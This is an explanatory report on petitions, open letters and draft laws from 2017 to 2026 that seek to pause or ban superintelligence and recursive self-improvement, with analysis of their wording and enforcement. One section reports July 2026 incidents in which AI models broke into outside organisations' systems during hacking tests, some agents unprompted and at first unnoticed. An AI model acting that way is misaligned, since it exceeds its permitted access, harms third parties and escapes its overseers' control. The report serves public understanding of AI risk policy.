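# Petitions to Regulate AI to Prevent an Intelligence Explosion: What They Ask For and How They Are Received

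## The feared intelligence explosion and the history of petitions against it

An intelligence explosion is a feared process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster until they far exceed human abilities. Nobody has observed one, but since 2023 growing numbers of people have asked governments to act before one can start, first through open letters and more recently through draft laws that would pause or ban the most advanced AI development. The appeals vary considerably in their demands and signatories, but the fear behind them goes back to an argument that a mathematician published in 1965.

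### From Good's machine to superintelligence

The mathematician was Irving John Good, who then held a research post at Oxford. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces his argument. He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

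Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later worry is about whether that condition would hold. Good himself did not call for restraint. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would follow.

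The idea got its other name, the singularity, from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that existing models of the world would stop working once greater-than-human intelligence was created. John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in human history in the 1950s, though he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge expected a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out changes on living animals over generations, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that did the same at far higher speed would pull away from us much as we pulled away from other animals. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

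Vinge also thought laws against it would fail, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Anyone who petitions a single government has to answer this objection. The sponsors of the British and American bills of September 2026 try to do so by requiring their governments to seek a worldwide treaty, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report on the two bills.

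In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, Jonathan Moreno, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that a great deal of regulation covers biological experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, but none covers engineering that might lead to the singularity. He suggested a review like the one that precedes a clinical trial, since a product recall would come too late. For the same reason, the petitioners want rules before anyone has demonstrated the kind of harm they fear, which makes their case unusually hard to prove.

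*Superintelligence* means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his 2014 book of that title. *Recursive self-improvement*, the mechanism in Good's argument, means AI designing better AI with little or no human part. The phrase probably comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Recursive self-improvement is a possible route to superintelligence, but either could happen without the other. Developers might reach superintelligence slowly, with people doing much of the work at every stage, and a self-improving system might improve rapidly at optimising AI software while gaining little elsewhere. A ban on one would therefore not automatically ban the other, so people drafting laws have to decide which they mean.

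### When a feedback loop dies out and when it runs away

The explosion might not follow, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. A better machine helps to find the next improvement, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose a company takes twelve months to double the ability of its best AI system, and the improved system then joins the research, while the staff and chips stay the same. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the system gets better at solving them, the system keeps improving, but more and more slowly. For example, if each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, the first five take 12, 18, 27, about 40 and about 61 months. That is some thirteen years in total, and the sixth doubling takes another seven and a half.

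If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first five take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months, about six weeks and about three weeks. The fifth finishes before the end of the second year, and in theory an unlimited number of further doublings fit into the few weeks that remain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an intelligence explosion in just this way, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No physical system will do that. At some point the loop would run short of chips, data or human judgement, and it would weaken. But even a stretch of self-sustaining acceleration would be a notable event, and the economists' paper gives a condition for one. It uses elasticities: an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. Write *A* for the efficiency of AI algorithms and *C*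 for the capability of AI systems. Then

$$E = e_{A \to \text{progress}} + \left(e_{A \to C} \times e_{C \to \text{progress}}\right)$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. The bracket is the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if *E* is above 1 and slows if *E* is below 1. In the example, *E* is about 0.4 for the loop that dies out and 2 for the runaway.

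For older industries, from farming to semiconductors, economists find that the first term alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. It is still unknown whether the bracket raises the value for AI above 1. Rapid progress doesn't settle the question, because the inputs have grown so fast that progress would look impressive even if the loop were well below the threshold. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

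Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation for September 2026. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and find that acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own). So the feedback loop exists, but on this estimate it is too weak to sustain acceleration, though they add that it has been getting stronger.

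That 9% deserves considerable caution because it rests on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and employs Cunningham, put the gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a self-reported figure of roughly 4 times in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Favaro and Clark, also writing for Anthropic, report that the lines of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and outsiders cannot check any of the company's numbers. In test results published by developers, their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what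 they spend on AI labour in their own research, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no data.

### What counts as a petition

News reports use "petition" for appeals that work under quite different rules. An official petition goes to a parliament or government under that body's own procedure, which sets the number of signatures that triggers a response. An early example is the UK Parliament petition *Introduce new regulations for the development of Artificial Intelligence*, from the parliament of 2017 to 2019, whose author warned that the technological singularity might arrive by 2045. It got 11 signatures in six months and needed 10,000 for a government response.

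Most of the famous appeals are open letters. A private body hosts the text and decides who may sign and how strictly to check names, and no government has to respond. The host usually lists well-known signatories first, and much of the letter's persuasive force comes from their standing. A click-to-sign campaign requires less of its supporters. The organiser supplies the wording, the supporter enters a name and perhaps a postcode, and the site adds one to a counter or sends a ready-made message to the supporter's representative. A large total is good evidence that the campaign reached many people, but weaker evidence that the signers would give up anything for the cause.

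A lawmakers' letter has few signers, but they can vote on whatever bill comes next. An employees' letter carries weight because its signers work on the systems in question and may be risking their careers by complaining. They may also own shares in their employers, which makes their motives harder to judge either way.

It makes little sense to add these signatures together, or to rank campaigns by their totals alone, because the eleven people who signed an official petition and the tens of thousands who signed an open letter did so through different processes.

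### From a conference principle to draft laws

The table sets out the main appeals in order, with the two bills that followed.

| Date | Appeal or bill | Kind | What its backers wanted, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Conference principles, open to signature | Strict safety and control measures for self-improving AI |
| 2017–2019 | British petition for new AI regulations | Official petition | Limits on development, for fear of the singularity |
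| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Open letter | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Open letter | Recognition of extinction risk as a global priority |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Open letter | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Open letter | A conditional prohibition of superintelligence |
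| July 2026 | Letter from staff of leading AI companies | Employees' letter | Attention to the risk that AI progress outruns control |
| 8 September 2026 | Alex Sobel's bill, United Kingdom | Bill | A ban on superintelligence |
| 23 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, United States | Bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, recurs in this list. It convened the Asilomar conference and hosted both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement on AI Risk came from the Center for AI Safety, which later explained that it meant this 2023 statement to establish that experts agreed about the danger, while the pause letter was a request for a specific policy with a clear time limit. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, combined the two aims and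 had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it. Critics immediately objected that it lacked details of how a ban would work.

The requests in the table become more demanding over time, and their addressees change. The Asilomar principles were mostly rules of conduct for the people building AI. The pause letter asked laboratories to act and governments to step in if they did not. By October 2025 petitioners were asking for a prohibition, and within a year legislators had put one into bills. Mynet reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the British bill and advised on the American one.

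Petitions have addressed the mechanism of the explosion less consistently. The Asilomar principles explicitly mention recursive self-improvement, while the open letters of 2023 and 2025 mostly concern the result, AI more powerful than people can manage, and not how it would come about. The mechanism came up again in 2026, when the employees who wrote in July, more than 1,000 scientists by US Senator Bernie Sanders's count, warned of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) gives the passage as Sanders quoted it. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill Sanders drew up with Representative Greg Casar would outlaw what Casar calls "AI building AI".

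### The incidents of July 2026 and a resignation

Until the summer of 2026, the campaigners had to argue mainly from theory and forecasts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports both disclosures and notes that a configuration error had given Anthropic's models internet access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

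In both incidents the models attacked other people's computers but did not redesign themselves, so neither was an intelligence explosion, even a small one. The incidents are relevant to Good's condition about control. In OpenAI's case, a large group of agents hacked another company without being told to, and at first nobody noticed. This is evidence that developers can lose track of their current systems. It is little evidence of how fast future systems will improve, so a person could take the July events very seriously and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely.

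Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, US time, and wrote on X that his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might be needed. His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which answers the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value.

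Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. On CNN he said that current models pose no risk of extinction. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. These statements are good evidence of what some people inside the companies think,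 but they don't establish that those people are right.

Coxon can't be credited with the bills, even though they arrived in the month Coxon resigned. Sobel brought his bill to the House of Commons on the day of the resignation, and Sanders had announced his own on 3 September, though he and Casar unveiled it only on the 23rd, when the Los Angeles Times published *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The July incidents are much more likely to have prompted the bills. Sanders opened his announcement with messages that OpenAI's agents had written to one another during the episode, and he gave their behaviour as a reason for the ban.

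## What the petitions ask for

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, signed four of the best-known appeals between March 2023 and October 2025. He supported a six-month halt in training, a one-sentence warning about human extinction, an international agreement on limits, and a prohibition of superintelligence. A person can reasonably want all four, but a government that granted one would have done little about the others, and two of the texts don't mention governments.

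### Pauses, bans and pacing

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It set no maximum. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause wasn't meant to stop other AI research or the use of products already on the market. The letter also said that powerful systems should not be developed until people are confident that the risks are manageable. That could take far longer than six months, but the organisers didn't make it a condition for ending the pause.

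The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the development will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would last until both conditions are met, however long that takes.

A permanent ban, unlike a conditional one, sets no conditions for lifting it. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British bill, wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI, and gives no condition under which that would become acceptable. *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, an official British petition by Woolley that was open until September 2026, asks for a global agreement to ban superintelligence and an agreed "safe path" for other advanced AI. A legislature can still repeal a permanent ban, but a developer would have to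 persuade lawmakers that they were wrong or that the world has changed. Under a conditional ban, the developer could instead try to show that the conditions have been met.

Pacing means slowing progress without prohibiting any class of system. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but leave open whether anyone should use them. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reports that the staff urged the government to slow AI development,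 whereas The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly notes that they asked for neither a stop nor a pause.

The campaigners' own labels are also unreliable. In PauseAI (2024), the protest group of that name proposes a halt "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". This is a conditional prohibition, because it has no end date and would lift only when both conditions are met. The group adds that aligning AI with human intentions may prove impossible, and that governments should then never allow the training, so its "pause" could become a permanent ban.

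Some appeals propose no specific restrictions. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask for a law. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of putting guardrails and institutions in place, but the statement people signed mentions neither. The civil-society groups behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want governments to agree on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. They endorse no particular line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

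Private citizens have tended to ask for rules in general terms. The archived UK Parliament petition, which mentioned the singularity and 2045 and cited Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, asked for "new regulations" without saying what they should contain. *Call for Global Safeguards and International Limits on Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, posted by an unnamed petitioner on the petition-hosting site Change.org in December 2025, is more specific. It makes five demands, including binding treaties and independent audits, but does not ask for a ban or pause on superintelligence. Another Change.org petition, *Ban Superintelligence*, is written on behalf of "parents, professionals, and citizens", but a campaign group called StakeOut.AI started it.

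| Appeal | What would stop | Who must act | How long, and what would end it | Enforcement | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament petition, 2017–2019 | AI development "without limits" | British government | No answer | No answer | Singularity named, mechanism absent |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to agree quickly | At least six months | A "public and verifiable" pause, method left open | Absent |
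| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Nothing | Nobody in particular | Not applicable | None | Absent |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | All UN member states | Until safe methods and democratic control exist | International agency, chip tracking, inspections | Absent |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours still to be chosen | Governments, by the end of 2026 | No end | Treaty, national laws, possibly an inspection body | One example in the FAQ |
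| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in | None | Absent |
| *Call for Global Safeguards and International Limits on Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, December 2025 | Life-and-death decisions by autonomous systems | Governments and international institutions | No end | Audits and global oversight | Absent |
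| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026, as thezvi reprints it | Nothing yet | US government, within an international effort | Not applicable | The tools are the request | Central, as automated AI research |
| Woolley, 2026 | Development of superintelligence | British government, through a global agreement | No end | No answer | Absent |
| ControlAI | Creation of superintelligence by anyone | "We" | No end | No answer | Only in a supporter's comment |
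| *Ban Superintelligence* | Superintelligence and a list of "synonyms" | Leaders and decision-makers | Until science has shown that safety standards work | Oversight and international regulation, no method | Absent |

### Where the line falls

The 2023 letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". When people complained, the Future of Life Institute replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not give a number for that threshold.

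PauseAI's proposed halt would cover any general AI model that meets one of three tests: more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns during training), more than 10^25 operations of training compute, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's. Narrow tools, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would be exempt. A cluster of chips doing 10^18 useful operations a second would take nearly four months to reach the compute threshold. An inspector can estimate a model's size and training compute before training starts. The capability test is meant to catch small models that are unusually capable, but it requires predicting what a model will be able to do before it exists. PauseAI also wants a new international agency to approve training runs for models above a much lower size. It suggests a billion parameters, a thousandth of the threshold for the halt.

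A fixed limit also goes out of date. One set at GPT-4's level affected a handful of companies in March 2023 and affects many more once others have caught up. A February 2025 revision of PauseAI (2025) replaces GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems", which keeps the restriction on the leading companies but leaves someone else to define the limit. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same computation, so a model under a compute threshold gradually becomes as capable as one that used to be over it. For this reason, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, another open letter, calls for international compute thresholds with a procedure for lowering them over time.

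PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of better training methods, and even limiting improvements in chips. In 2023 the organisers of the pause letter said their request concerned "a very small pool of actors". But restrictions on publishing and chip design would affect universities and hardware firms all over the world, and a long halt based on limiting compute would probably need something like them.

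In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described the result it feared, AI that beats all humans at essentially every intellectual task, instead of setting a threshold. This description matches the fear much better than a count of operations does, but an inspector can't apply it to a plan for a training run. If a laboratory's next model were likely to beat every human at most intellectual tasks but lose to some humans at the rest, the laboratory could say that the model falls short of the definition. It could say the same of each later model until one met it. Anyone turning the statement into law needs a test that works before then.

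Near the top, StakeOut.AI's petition *Ban Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outsmarts the best human brains in every field. At the very end, it extends the moratorium to a list of "synonyms", including AI of human-level competence and "advanced AI", meaning systems far beyond today's. These terms aren't synonyms for superintelligence, so a person who signs after reading only the title has also asked for a ban on human-level AI. Elsewhere, the petition asks for a ban only on "uncontrollable" superintelligence, and a developer who claimed to control its system could say that the ban didn't apply to it.

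### Self-improvement in the texts

A limit on large training runs may do little about the feedback loop that the petitioners fear. During a pause like the one proposed in 2023, a laboratory could stay below the threshold and still use its existing AI systems to look for better algorithms and test them on small models. The algorithms would keep improving despite the cap on computing power per run, and the laboratory could use everything it had found as soon as the pause ended. PauseAI's limits on publication would slow the spread of such discoveries between companies but wouldn't stop a company from using its own.

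The few appeals that name self-improvement have other problems. On ControlAI's site, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls for "hard limits, now, on the development of recursively self-improving AI", but the campaign's own demand concerns superintelligence. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest, as one possible red line, a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The ban would cover a system that escaped and began to modify itself, but the exception is large enough to let a company deliberately hand its research over to AI, because its managers would have authorised it. The employees who wrote in July 2026 were worried about such automated research inside companies.

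*Pacing the Frontier* is the only major appeal that focuses on automated AI research, and it does not call for any restrictions. None of the best-known petitions asks for a legal limit specifically on AI that builds AI.

### Who would act, and who would check

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute first asked the laboratories to pause together in a way that outsiders could verify. If that couldn't happen quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, marking of AI-made content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research, among other things.

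The Future of Life Institute admitted that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would create the political will for it. Asked whether other countries might overtake the pausing companies, it answered that six months was too short for them to catch up. Both answers are plausible, but the second depends on the pause being short. If governments need years to build the institutions, a pause that lasted until the institutions were ready would also give competitors years to catch up.

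PauseAI has the fullest plan for enforcement. It wants a treaty signed by every UN member state and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Its plan is to verify compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers. PauseAI argues that this is feasible because a few firms dominate the supply of AI chips. It also says that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause immediately, but that no country can be expected to hold a long pause alone. The request for national pauses is therefore best read as a stopgap.

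The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 that is already operational and has robust enforcement. In the FAQ, the organisers describe considerably smaller steps that might happen by then, either the start of a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching talks on a treaty. Enforcement by national regulators, and perhaps an international inspection body, would come after those talks. The organisers could therefore achieve their plan for 2026 without getting the agreement their signatories called for.

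The Statement on Superintelligence is not addressed to anyone, which seems deliberate. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said the aim was to stigmatise the race to superintelligence "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in", according to Castanet's news report on the launch, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. By his account, the statement is meant to influence public opinion first and legislation later.

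The employees who signed the 2026 petition directly asked the US government to support an effort to produce tools that somebody might later decide to use. They did not ask it to make a rule. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Even Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, said people would need much more clarity about what pacing the frontier means.

### The two conditions for lifting the prohibition

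Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Castanet quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His distinction has some merit, since nobody may sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe enough, and people don't usually call that a ban on medicine.

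The statement's wording doesn't fit the comparison, though. A drug company may develop and test its compound before approval, whereas the statement prohibits development. The drug company also knows which regulator to apply to and what evidence to bring. The statement's requirement of "strong public buy-in" is separate from safety. If every expert agreed that a superintelligence would be perfectly safe but the public still didn't want one, the prohibition would stay, which Russell's summary leaves out. Even if both conditions were met, the phrase "not lifted before" wouldn't require the prohibition to end.

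Russell's other remarks also count against his description. On ControlAI's site, he argues that developers can't currently comply with any effective regulation because they don't understand what they are building. If so, a legal requirement for adequate safety would today have the same effect as a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the proposal a "moratorium", which seems fair if the term is understood to include a moratorium with conditions and no end date. Russell is right that the signatories allowed for the prohibition to be lifted, but until someone satisfies the conditions, it is a prohibition in the ordinary sense.

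Whether the restriction could be lifted in practice depends on who judges that the conditions for lifting it have been met. One condition is scientific consensus. If a government polled 1,000 AI researchers, 800 might say that superintelligence can now be built safely. On many scientific questions 80% would look like broad agreement, but here the other 200 might be predicting that everyone will die. The result would also depend on who was polled. Many of the people who know the most about advanced AI work for its developers. Including them would give the companies a say in lifting the restriction on themselves, but excluding them would lose much of the expertise. A panel of national academies would avoid some of these problems, but people would then fight over who sits on it.

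The wording also requires agreement that "it will be done safely", which is a prediction about superintelligence development in general. Scientists might trust one laboratory's methods and distrust another's. The statement has no procedure for licensing only the careful laboratory, so either doubts about the careless one keep the prohibition in place for every laboratory, or trust in the careful one lifts it for all of them.

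Researchers would also have little evidence, since they couldn't build a superintelligence to test it. They would have to reason from theory or from the behaviour of weaker systems, and even that is difficult at present. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a comment from the employees' letter by Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google. He says that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but they can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. A consensus based only on good behaviour in tests would not deserve much confidence.

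"Strong public buy-in" is even harder to define. The feared harm is global, so the relevant public presumably is too, but no institution can hold a binding worldwide vote. Within one country, a government could use opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in the legislature. Poll results change over time and with the wording, and a question that mentions cures for cancer will get different answers from one that mentions unemployment. Accepting a legislature's vote as buy-in would add no further requirement, because the legislature would have to vote to lift the prohibition anyway. A referendum would add one, but the signatories didn't ask for it. They also didn't say whether the prohibition should return if the public later changed its mind.

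In practice, the government that enacted the prohibition would settle these questions, so the same thirty words could lead to a short delay or to something close to a permanent ban. A government keen on AI could appoint a friendly panel and commission a favourable poll, while a hostile one could keep finding the consensus too narrow for decades.

### What brevity gains and costs

These gaps seem deliberate. The Center for AI Safety said it kept the extinction statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. The organisers of the 2025 statement gave nearly the same reason. Common knowledge means that everyone can see that everyone else knows, and it matters when each person or company is afraid to move first. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*,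 thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the AI laboratories could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

A short text can also attract signatories who agree on little else. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. If it had put a United Nations agency in charge, one of them might well not have signed. The red lines call goes into more detail but never mentions extinction, which probably made it easier for former heads of state to sign. The 2023 letter was much longer, and the Future of Life Institute soon had to acknowledge that some signatories were hedging and that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

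Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, set out the drawbacks of the employees' letter in a clause-by-clause reading, which thezvi reproduces. He approved of the warning that capabilities might accelerate beyond human control, but he thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. An ordinary reader would take it to mean problems like that month's hacking incidents, while many signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. He also objected to the mention of "security measures", which he considers futile once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it, arguing that the letter went about as far as it could without losing important signatories.

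Soares's objection is a good reason not to read too much into the signatures. It is significant that more than a thousand employees publicly asked for the option to slow down, but their signatures don't show what they expect to happen without it. Some of their comments, in akrolsmir's copy, are hard to reconcile. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because planning would be better than improvising in a crisis. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that a badly designed pause would concentrate power in a few hands.

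Of the 1,134 signatories at that point, 267 had withheld their names. Only 70 had left a comment, so the reasons of the other 94% are unknown. Jacob Coxon is also a signatory. When he resigned six weeks later, he suggested a temporary ban, which goes well beyond anything in the letter.

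## What the draft laws would prohibit

A law against building superintelligence can't leave the term's meaning to the reader, as a petition can, because a court would have to decide whether a particular AI system qualifies before punishing anybody for building it. The two bills of September 2026 and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares's organisation, all try to supply rules that officials could apply. Their tests are quite different, based on how well a system performs compared with people, what damage it could do to a state, and how much computation went into training it.

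### A ban and a pause in one American bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and place a temporary pause on a much wider class of systems. After the pause, companies would need federal permission to build or release any system in that class.

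The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easily modified to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only systems that exceed human performance across "most domains". A machine that only matched people across a broad range of work would have been illegal under the first wording but is not covered by this part of the second. The new wording is closer to what the petitioners fear, but it leaves a smaller safety margin, since a machine as good as people at AI research might be enough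 to start the feedback loop.

Neither wording specifies which humans a system should be compared with. Suppose officials tested a system in 100 subjects, from tax law to chess, and found that it beat the average adult in 80, the average professional in 45 and the best living expert in 10. It would be a superintelligence compared with average adults, but not with professionals or the best experts. The choice of subjects also matters, because a list with thirty branches of mathematics would give a different answer from a list with one.

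Under the second part of the definition, a system also counts if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the system must be able both to plan this and to carry it out. A system without general intelligence might still qualify if it could design a sufficiently lethal virus and get it released.

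The Standard reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the secretary in charge of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) or deploy one that was still unreleased. Companies could presumably keep selling the models they had already released.

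A halt on modification would stop repairs as well as improvements. If a company learned during the pause that its model was helping people make poisons, it would normally retrain the model to refuse, which would be a modification. The Standard mentions no exception for such cases. But the sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That would usually require changing a model, so officials would need some way to allow it.

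Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions are much easier to check than the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires, but they are also easy to manipulate. Congress could prolong the pause by underfunding the department, or a president could do so by leaving its posts vacant, even if nobody had judged the technology too dangerous. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

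Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which a board of AI experts would advise. The company would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials could therefore reject a system while it was still a plan, but neither part of the superintelligence definition would let them do so with much confidence.

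People who recklessly breach certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard also mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

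In criminal law, "recklessly" generally means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a developer meant to build a superintelligence. The sponsors also want to punish attempts to violate or circumvent the bill. Otherwise, a developer who risked building a superintelligence but produced something weaker might have committed no offence under the ban.

The bill's international clause would commit the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, with the new department working alongside the State Department. The sponsors also propose export controls and coordination with allies. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause before such an agreement exists.

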